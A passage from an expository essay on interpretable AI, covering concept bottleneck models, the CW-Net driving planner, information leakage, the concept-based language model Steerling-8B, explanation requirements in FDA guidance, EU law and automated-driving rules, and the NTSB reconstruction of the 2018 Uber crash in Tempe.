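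For images, Rudin makes a weaker claim: deep learning has brought major gains in accuracy, but developers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing them. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh and colleagues tested this with networks of the form

$$\hat c=g(x),\qquad \hat y=f(\hat c).$$

The network $g$ turns an image $x$ into concept values $\hat c$, and $f$ turns those values into a decision $\hat y$. Developers need training images labeled with both the concepts and the correct decision. They can train $g$ and $f$ independently, or train them jointly to reduce errors in both the concepts and the decision.

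The best concept network graded arthritis on knee X-rays with a root-mean-square error of about 0.42 grades, slightly better than the 0.44 of an ordinary network. The concept network misidentified about 20 percent of bird photographs, compared with 17 or 18 percent for the ordinary one. Concept networks also let a doctor overwrite a wrong concept value and rerun the last step. Correcting two concepts per knee reduced the error from about 0.4 to 0.3.

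A concept network's accuracy depends heavily on its list of concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives the example of a network that must recognise reptiles but has no concept for scales. Experts rarely know in advance every concept a task will need, and labelling thousands of images for each one is expensive. Some developers have other AI models choose and label the concepts, but Espinosa Zarlenga notes that the resulting networks still tend to be less accurate than black boxes. MIT News, in *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions*, describes a method that turns any computer vision model into one that explains its predictions through concepts. The method is intended for use in health care and automated driving.

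Rudin has worked on applications in health care, criminal justice, energy and finance, and reports that she has never found a high-stakes one that needed a complete black box. Much of the data in those fields comes in tables. A self-driving car has to plan from cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, so a concept layer is more realistic for driving than a short list of rules.

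### CW-Net: a concept layer in a driving planner

*Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) introduced CW-Net (Concept-Wrapper Network), which inserts a concept layer into an existing driving planner. The researchers came from MIT and the robotaxi developer Motional. *Nature* published the final version on September 2, 2026.

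The original planner gives each candidate trajectory a number called a reward, and the car follows the trajectory with the highest one. Kenny and colleagues replaced the layer that calculates the reward with a concept layer and a new reward layer. In outline, the change is

$$r_i=R(h_i)\quad\longrightarrow\quad c_i=C(h_i),\qquad \tilde r_i=\tilde R(c_i).$$

Here $h_i$ stands for the values that the planner's earlier layers compute for candidate $i$, and $R$ is the original reward layer. The concept layer $C$ turns those values into concept values $c_i$ for concepts such as "close to cyclist" and "approaching stopped vehicle". The new reward layer $\tilde R$ receives only the concept values. Training pushes the concept values toward the labels in the data, and the altered planner's decisions toward those of the original planner. The training data contained 130 million labelled examples, according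 to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*.

A concept can determine the decision. In a simplified example with invented numbers, the reward is the value of "making progress" minus twice the value of "approaching stopped vehicle".

| Candidate | Making progress | Approaching stopped vehicle | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.7 |
| Stop | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.3 |

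The car stops because stopping has the higher reward, −0.3. If an engineer sets "approaching stopped vehicle" to zero for both candidates, the rewards become 0.9 for continuing and 0.1 for stopping, and the car continues. The stopped-vehicle value therefore caused the stop, whether or not there was a vehicle on the road.

Momchil Tomov of Motional, one of the paper's senior authors, writes in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (2026) that CW-Net's driving performance differed from that of leading planners by less than 1 percent. This fits Rudin's view that interpretability need not reduce accuracy much, even for data that isn't tabular. But the team used an earlier, experimental planner with notable gaps, so the result may not hold for a better one.

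### Three cases on a closed course

In one test with a safety driver, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone. The driver assumed the cone was the cause, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed it. CW-Net's display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although the road ahead was empty. Tomov says the planner was "hallucinating" a stopped vehicle because of its training data.

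Removing the cone disproved the driver's explanation but did not confirm the one on the display. The planner's internal values may have resembled those it computes for a real stopped vehicle, or the concept unit may have responded to something else, such as the layout of the track. Engineers could set the concept to zero and rerun the planner to see whether the unit caused the stop, but they would have to change the scene to find out what had activated the unit.

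In another case, the car stopped for a cyclist every time, and the driver assumed that the planner was responding to the cyclist. But the value for "close to cyclist" stayed low, and the driver became more cautious. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* reports that the team later found that the car's perception system had detected the cyclist, but nobody had configured the planner to use that information. The planner chose paths that would have led to a collision, and a backup braking system stopped the car.

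Here the explanation pointed to a fault that the car's behaviour did not show. The low value was only a clue, because a concept layer can fail to register a cyclist that still affects the planner's output. Only the later analysis established the cause.

In the remaining case, which involved parked cars, Kenny and colleagues used a parallel version of CW-Net. Its concept layer runs beside the original reward layer, which still makes the decision. The displayed concepts were therefore a post-hoc explanation, and the design did not guarantee that they were correct.

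### What the studies of CW-Net's users measured

Kenny and colleagues also ran an online study with 120 people, reported in the 2024 preprint, and measured how strongly participants agreed with a mistaken belief about why the car behaved as it did. Average agreement was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 without them.

The difference is large, but it does not depend on the concept layer being part of the planner. Anyone who reads "approaching stopped vehicle" has a reason to stop blaming the cone, and a post-hoc method that displayed the same words would probably have had the same effect. The study also used cases in which the team had found the explanation informative. Testing whether people can recognise a misleading concept would require cases in which the display is wrong.

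The Rundown describes further studies reported in the *Nature* version. One involved nine experts from Motional and 30 other people. Another, with 99 participants, used recordings from public roads in Las Vegas to compare CW-Net's concepts with information about speed and steering. Explanations improved participants' predictions of the car's behaviour, including in surprising situations. But a person was driving the car in the recordings, so the planner did not cause its movements. The study is therefore better evidence that concepts help people follow a traffic scene than that they explain a planner's decisions.

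The researchers describe CW-Net on their project page as a proof of concept, tested in a limited number of scenarios with one type of planner. Drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities on the display, and the studies do not show whether the explanations prevent crashes.

### Causal and semantic faithfulness

Eoin Kenny, the paper's lead author, told MIT News that CW-Net is "causally faithful in how it makes decisions". In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) distinguish causal faithfulness from semantic faithfulness, which matters just as much to a reader. An explanation is causally faithful if the values it reports are used in the computation and correctly predict what happens when someone changes them. It is semantically faithful if the names it gives those values describe what they stand for and the named values account for enough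 of the output.

CW-Net's main design satisfies much of the causal requirement, since its reward layer receives only the concept values. The evidence that the concept names are right is much weaker. According to the 2024 preprint, 23 percent of the concepts CW-Net reported were really present (precision), and it reported 77 percent of the concepts that were present (recall).

Suppose a stopped vehicle is ahead in 30 of 1,000 scenes. At those rates, the layer reports a stopped vehicle in 100 scenes, correctly in 23 and falsely in 77, and misses one in 7 others. Its precision is low partly because stopped vehicles are rare, since it gives a false report in only 8 percent of the 970 scenes without one. But a safety driver who relies on the display would still see more than three false reports of a stopped vehicle for every correct one.

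These figures seem to conflict with MIT News's statement that the large training set lets CW-Net identify concepts accurately. The published version may use a better concept layer than the preprint, though The Rundown reports that its supplementary results also show classification errors. A wrong concept value can still cause the car to brake, in which case the driver learns which unit affected the decision but gets a false description of the scene.

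The explanation also covers only part of the driving system. The earlier layers that compute $h_i$ remain a black box, so the display cannot show why the stopped-vehicle value rose on an empty road. The explanation also leaves out the trajectory generator, the part of the planner that produces the candidate trajectories. If every candidate brakes, the car brakes whatever the concept values are. Kenny and colleagues dropped a fourth case because the trajectory generator, not the displayed concept, had caused the car to brake.

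Tomov writes that if the car brakes, a concept triggered the braking and the car can name that concept, but this is true only when the reward layer's choice determines the car's motion. In the cyclist case from the same article, the backup system braked the car. A complete explanation of such a stop would have to include the backup system's override of the planner.

### Information leakage

A concept value can also be accurate about the scene and still carry information beyond the concept it is named for, which researchers call leakage. Leakage occurs because the value is usually a number between 0 and 1, and small differences in that number can encode extra information that the final layer uses.

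Suppose 100 of 200 patients have a cloudy lung, and 60 of those 100 have pneumonia. None of the patients with clear lungs has it. A model that uses only whether the lung is cloudy does best by diagnosing pneumonia in every patient with a cloudy lung. It correctly diagnoses 160 of the 200 patients, or 80 percent. If a network with the single concept "cloudy lung" correctly diagnoses 95 percent, the extra information must have come from elsewhere in the image.

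For instance, the concept layer might return 0.9 for a cloudy lung on an X-ray with a hospital tag and 0.8 for the same lung without the tag. If the tag usually accompanies pneumonia, the final layer can diagnose pneumonia only when the value is above 0.85. A doctor would read both values as "cloudy lung" and would not learn that the tag changed the diagnosis.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as this surplus in accuracy,

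$$\Lambda=\max(\mathrm{ACC}_{f}-\mathrm{ACC}_{\text{optimal}},\,0),$$

where $\mathrm{ACC}_f$ is the accuracy of the network and $\mathrm{ACC}_{\text{optimal}}$ is the best accuracy that anyone could achieve from the true concepts. In the example, $\Lambda$ is 0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15. The measure can miss leakage in a network that makes enough other errors to stay below the optimum.

With leakage, an accurate correction by a doctor can also produce a wrong diagnosis. Suppose a patient has a cloudy lung, no pneumonia and no tag. The concept value is 0.8, and the network correctly rules out pneumonia. If a radiologist confirms the cloudy lung by setting the value to 1, the final layer diagnoses pneumonia, because the new value overwrites the 0.8 that encoded the absence of a tag.

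Other measures use mutual information, $I(A;B)$, which is how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. Let $C_i$ be the true value of concept $i$, $\hat C_i$ the network's value for it, and $Y$ the correct answer. Leakage about the answer and leakage about another concept $j$ occur when, respectively,

$$I(\hat C_i;Y)>I(C_i;Y),\qquad I(\hat C_i;C_j)>I(C_i;C_j).$$

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) estimated both kinds of leakage in four types of concept model. It measured leakage between concepts by comparing pairs of predicted concepts with pairs of true ones. A score of zero means no extra information.

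| Model | How it represents concepts or reaches the answer | Leakage about the answer | Leakage between concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | One number per concept | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| CEM | A list of numbers per concept | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| ProbCBM | A probability distribution per concept | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| ECBM | Predicts the answer from the image | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

CEM and ProbCBM leaked about twice as much about the answer as the plain concept model, as expected, since a richer representation has more room for extra information. The experiment used a single random seed for each model, so the small gap between CEM and ProbCBM may be chance. ECBM scored near zero because it does not use its concepts to reach the answer, and so they carry little hidden information about it. Low leakage therefore does not show that a model's explanations are faithful.

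Developers can limit leakage by rounding each concept value to yes or no before the final layer uses it, as *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes. In the example, 0.8 and 0.9 would both become yes, which would remove the code for the tag and reduce accuracy to 80 percent. Training the concept layer independently of the final answer also helps, because training then doesn't push it to encode the answer. In Koh and colleagues' bird experiment, however, independent training raised the error rate from about 20 to 24 percent.

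Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is worth having. In experiments on bird photographs, networks trained to limit leakage lost more accuracy when the list of concepts was short. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes training networks to stay accurate when a user supplies all the true concept values, which would prevent failures like the one in the radiologist example above. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) takes a position in between, that leakage about the answer can be useful if developers control it, but leakage between concepts is always undesirable.

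The proposal protects a doctor's ability to correct the network, but the doctor still cannot see what the extra information is. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when the list of concepts is incomplete, even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions. That is true of the whole network, because nobody can see how it computes its concept values. But if those values are yes or no and nothing leaks, the reader at least knows everything the final layer used. With leakage, a hospital tag can determine the diagnosis in the final layer too. Espinosa Zarlenga agrees that such shortcuts are a legitimate concern but considers them a general problem of neural networks.

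CW-Net could leak as well. Its altered planner drives almost as well as the original, which suggests that either the named concepts cover nearly everything the planner needs, or their exact values carry more information than their names suggest. Engineers could test for this by rounding the concept values or replacing them with the true labels, then checking whether the car still drives as well.

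### A language model with 33,000 named concepts

In August 2026, Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs applied the approach to language with Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. No suitable list of concepts existed, so they built a system called Atlas that extracted over 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and labelled more than a trillion tokens of text. In a blind test, people rated how well names for a concept fitted the words associated with it. Names from Atlas averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by people.

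A transformer normally passes a list of numbers, $h$, to a final layer that scores every possible next token. Steerling-8B divides that list into three parts:

$$\bar h=\hat k+\hat u+\varepsilon,\qquad s_y=W_y\cdot\hat k+W_y\cdot\hat u+W_y\cdot\varepsilon.$$

The first part, $\hat k$, is the sum of the contributions from named concepts. The second, $\hat u$, comes from "unknown" concepts, which the model learns without labels. The remainder is $\varepsilon$. $W_y$ contains the final layer's weights for token $y$, and $s_y$ is the token's score. Each score is therefore an exact sum of contributions.

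Madsen and colleagues define $\varepsilon$ as $h-\hat k-\hat u$, so the three parts always add up exactly to the original $h$, even if the concepts are useless. The explanation is informative only if the remainder $\varepsilon$ is small and the concepts are named correctly. During training, the researchers randomly removed the remainder to discourage the model from relying on it. They also sometimes replaced the predicted concepts with the labelled ones, which reduces the pressure on the concept predictions to carry unrelated information.

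Concepts account for 87.6 percent of the total size of the contributions in Steerling-8B. This figure includes the unknown concepts, which outnumber the named ones three to one, so the share that a person can read is smaller. The figure also doesn't account for contributions that cancel out. If named concepts add 5 to a token's score, unknown ones subtract 3 and the remainder adds 1, the concepts' share is 8/9, or 89 percent, but the remainder supplies a third of the final score of 3. Madsen and colleagues could have removed the remainder, but doing so reduced the model's capability too much.

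To measure how much interpretability reduces performance, they trained small models with and without the concept module across a 1,000-fold range of computation. They conclude that the module reduces performance by a small amount that does not grow with scale, and that measures of interpretability improve as models grow. The smallest models are a poor guide to larger ones because the module accounts for about 89 percent of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model, compared with 4 percent in Steerling-8B. Still, the error in predicting text that they projected for Steerling-8B from the small models, 2.61, was fairly close to the measured value of 2.72.

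Steerling-8B's average benchmark score was within about 10 percent of the scores of open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. Those models also differ in data and design, so the gap does not measure the effect of the concept layer alone. The result is good evidence that a concept layer can work in a language model of this size. Concluding that it would also work in the far larger models people use for difficult tasks would be an extrapolation.

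Madsen and colleagues also tried to control the text by strengthening one concept at a time. After the main stage of training, this method expressed the intended concept more strongly than a written request did (1.07 out of 2, compared with 0.91), but the text was of lower quality (0.97, compared with 1.59). About a third of the concepts did not become active at any strength. Training had not included strengthening concepts in this way, so the researchers added a stage that did.

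## What regulators, courts and crash investigators require

A model that decides through its explanation takes extra work to build and can be somewhat less accurate, so developers are more likely to build one if the law requires explanations to be faithful. Most current rules require only an explanation or a record of some kind. The clearest requirement that explanations be faithful comes from a European court case about a mobile phone contract.

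### US guidance on software that advises doctors

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises health professionals. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software*, whose current version dates from January 29, 2026, explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The guidance makes recommendations and, unlike the Act, is not binding.

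To be exempt, software must meet four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart trace. It must work with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines. It must support a professional's decision without directing it. The developer must also intend it to let the professional "independently review the basis" for each recommendation instead of relying primarily on it.

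The criterion on images excludes all software that reads X-rays or photographs of moles, with or without a heatmap. FDA also excludes software for urgent decisions, because a doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice, so a sepsis alarm remains a device. The law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the agency has not settled which decisions count as time-critical. In one of FDA's examples, the agency does not intend to regulate a program that predicts future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, provided it meets the other criteria, but would regulate the same program if it predicted trouble in the next 24 hours.

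The basis that software shows for its recommendation matters most for slower decisions that draw on a patient's record. The FDA recommends that developers describe the inputs, method, data and validation in plain language, even if the software is complex or proprietary. It also wants doctors to understand how "the logic was applied for the patient". One of its examples of software that fails the test is a program that suggests follow-up after a yearly mammogram, partly because the doctor cannot see "the key variables that influenced the recommendations".

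Read literally, a request for the variables that influence a recommendation calls for a faithful explanation, because a variable can influence a recommendation only if the program uses it. But FDA does not recommend any test of whether a displayed list contains the right variables. It asks developers to report how they validated the algorithm and its recommendations, and adds that some may need to test usability. A usability test can show that doctors understand the list, but not that the list is correct.

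### A doctor who reviews the wrong basis

Suppose the developer of the mammogram program adds a list of key variables. For one patient, the program recommends an ultrasound based on the clinic's code, because one clinic in the training data treated many high-risk women. But the list shows dense breast tissue and a family history of cancer. The doctor finds both in the record, considers them good reasons for an ultrasound, and agrees. The patient is not harmed, since the listed reasons justify the ultrasound by themselves.

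The next patient has the same tissue and family history but attends another clinic. The program recommends only routine screening and lists the normal mammogram as the key variable. The mammogram was normal and is relevant, so the doctor may accept the advice, and the patient would then miss the ultrasound that the first patient received. If the display had shown the clinic code in either case, the doctor would have had a reason to distrust the program.

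FDA's test is meant to make doctors use their own judgment. A sound medical argument helps them do that, whatever the program computed, if they can get from the listed facts to the decision without the program. They can do this in FDA's kidney failure example, where the software shows how the patient's details match the criteria in a published guideline. A sound argument helps much less with a risk score from a machine-learning model. No doctor can derive a risk of 7 percent from a list of three variables, so the doctor has to trust the number or the model behind it. Even a faithful list may not be enough, because many clinicians followed a biased model whose heatmap showed the fault.

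Under the exemption, the doctor's review replaces FDA's, so if the basis shown for a recommendation is unfaithful, neither the doctor nor FDA has checked what the model relies on. A hospital could ask the developer to change listed and unlisted variables in a sample of records and report how often each change alters the recommendation. The developer would have to repeat the test after retraining the model, because retraining can reorder SHAP rankings.

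In 2024, the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators published *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, a set of nonbinding guiding principles for machine-learning software that still counts as a device. The regulators ask developers to communicate a device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic. They thus accept that the logic of some devices cannot be communicated, and they set no test for whether an explanation is accurate.

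### The right to know what a company "actually applied"

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), the explanation of an automated credit assessment contradicted its result. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet Austria's assessment rated her credit as too poor. When CK asked for the reasoning, Dun & Bradstreet Austria told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", but the score it sent her suggested very good credit.

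The Court ruled on February 27, 2025 that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people in CK's position a right to an explanation. The company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The word "actually" makes this close to a legal requirement of faithfulness. A surrogate model that matched the company's scores but used different features would not describe the procedure the company applied. The Court added that if the real assessment differed from the one CK received, Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how it reached the real result.

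The explanation must also be concise and intelligible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step satisfies the Court, but a company must still explain a complex calculation. The law therefore requires a simplification that accurately describes the real procedure. The Court suggested that the Austrian judges could accept an explanation that tells the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result.

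That is a counterfactual explanation. If the company obtains it by rerunning the real model, it is true of the model's behaviour but incomplete, as the fever-and-cough alarm showed. It may be all a customer needs to contest a refusal, but finding out whether the model treats a whole group unfairly would take many such comparisons.

The Austrian court worried that companies could give false explanations, and a right to a true one does little good if nobody can check it. Its expert wanted CK to receive the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year. The Court of Justice did not require all of this. If a company objects that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see. An Austrian rule that generally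 refused access in such cases is incompatible with the GDPR. So even if the customer never sees the formula, the court or authority could check the explanation against it.

The right covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. It probably doesn't cover a decision in which a doctor weighs a risk score against other evidence. In the earlier *SCHUFA* case, however, the Court treated a credit score as an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it, so the right might apply to a hospital whose staff routinely follow a score. It does not easily apply to a car's braking, which doesn't involve using personal data to evaluate anyone.

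### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes further duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for the organisations that use it to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them, which includes helping those people to interpret the output correctly and to stay aware that they may over-rely on it. Neither article sets a standard for how faithfully an explanation must describe what the model computes, although a false explanation makes the output harder to interpret correctly.

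Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This could be less than the GDPR requires. A hospital might truthfully explain that a score determined a patient's place in the queue without describing how the model computed the score.

As adopted in 2024, the Act treats medical software as high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it, so Articles 13 and 14 apply to many diagnostic models. Article 86 covers only a separate list of uses, which includes emergency triage but not medical devices in general. For cars, the Act leaves the detailed requirements to vehicle law, and EU lawmakers must take Articles 13 and 14 into account when they write that law.

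Articles 13 and 14 do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, so its starting date may differ.

### What automated cars must record

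Rules for automated cars focus on how the car drives and what it records. In June 2026, a UN forum adopted a regulation on automated driving systems, with support from markets including China, the EU, Japan and the United States. UN News (2026) reported then that it would probably enter into force about a month later. According to S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems*, manufacturers must manage safety throughout a system's life, test it credibly, monitor it after deployment and equip vehicles with data recorders. The car must also drive at least as well as a competent human, but it can meet all of these requirements without producing explanations of its decisions.

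The recorder stores time-stamped flags for events such as a collision, a severe failure or an unexpected handover to a person. TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* explains that such an event also starts a more detailed recording, which helps investigators work out what happened. The flags can show whether the automated system was in control. If it was, the company responsible for the system would be liable in Great Britain, instead of the person on board.

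Investigators need to be able to read the data without the manufacturer's private tools. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* calls for data they can retrieve through an interface that follows a publicly available standard. Before the vote, delegates considered a correction, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, that would make camera images mandatory from 7 seconds before to 7 seconds after a triggering event. Images show what was on the road, but not how the system classified it or why it chose a path.

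### How investigators reconstructed the crash in Tempe

On March 18, 2018, an automated Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's logs to work out what the driving system had computed in the seconds before the crash. The table lists the main entries, in which "other" is the system's label for an unknown object.

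| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Planned action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's way | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still, not in the car's way | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still, not in the car's way | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and along the next lane | None |
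| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, not in the car's way | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's way | Steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Withhold braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sound an alert and slow gradually |

The system's log shows that it detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the crash but never predicted that she would cross. The system's design explains why. Whenever the software changed an object's classification, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it could not calculate a direction of movement. It then treated the object as standing still or assumed that it would follow the lane, as a vehicle or bicycle usually does. The design also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

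Uber had deliberately programmed the system to withhold braking for one second in an emergency, while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, because the company feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. If a collision could no longer be avoided after that second, the system did not brake hard to reduce the impact.

Based on the logged speeds and times, a correct prediction as late as 2.5 seconds before impact could have prevented the crash, though with little room for delay. The car was then about 46 metres from the point of impact and moving at 20 metres per second. Uber's limits allowed braking to build up over 1.4 seconds to 7 metres per second squared. The car would have travelled about 26 metres during that build-up and another 16 metres before stopping, or 42 metres in all.

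Volvo, which built the car, ran a similar test of its own automatic braking, which was off whenever Uber's system was driving. Engineers simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Volvo's system avoided her in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention, not the software, as the probable cause. The operator was looking down towards a phone for most of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB also listed Uber's poor safety practices among the contributing factors. The reconstruction still gave engineers specific faults to repair. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's tracking history after reclassifying it and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when it cannot avoid a collision.

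### Logs and generated explanations as evidence

The logged label "bicycle" misidentified what was on the road, but it accurately recorded a step in the system's computation, because one component produced the label and another used it to predict a path. A sentence from a driving vision-language-action model may not play such a role in the model's computation, as the tests with mirrored motion histories showed.

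After a crash, a false explanation could be worse than none. If the Uber car had also carried a language model that wrote "Slow down for the pedestrian crossing ahead", investigators who trusted the text would have concluded that the system had recognised the pedestrian, and would have looked for a fault in the brakes. Instead, they used the logged classifications to trace the problem to the discarded tracking history.

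The log entries show that the classification kept changing, but not why. The NTSB confirmed the car's motion by comparing Uber's data with data from Volvo's control modules, but for the classifications it had only the system records that Uber supplied.

A newer model that goes from images to a path in one network may have no classifications to log. Its written reasoning might then be the only readable account of a decision. The proposed 14 seconds of images would have covered the Tempe crash from the woman's detection to the impact, but investigators could not tell from the images alone whether such a model had used its written reasoning. To find out, they would need the exact version of the model and all its inputs, including the car's recent motion and any random seed. They could then run the editing tests on that decision that researchers have run on open driving models.

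Such records matter even more when nobody is in the car. NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), released on March 3, describes a crash in Santa Monica, California, on January 23, 2026. A Waymo car with no one inside struck a 9-year-old who was crossing the road in a school zone. In Tempe, investigators could interview the operator and watch a video of where she was looking. Without an operator in the Santa Monica car, any account of why the car drove as it did has to come from its data and from the company that built its driving system.
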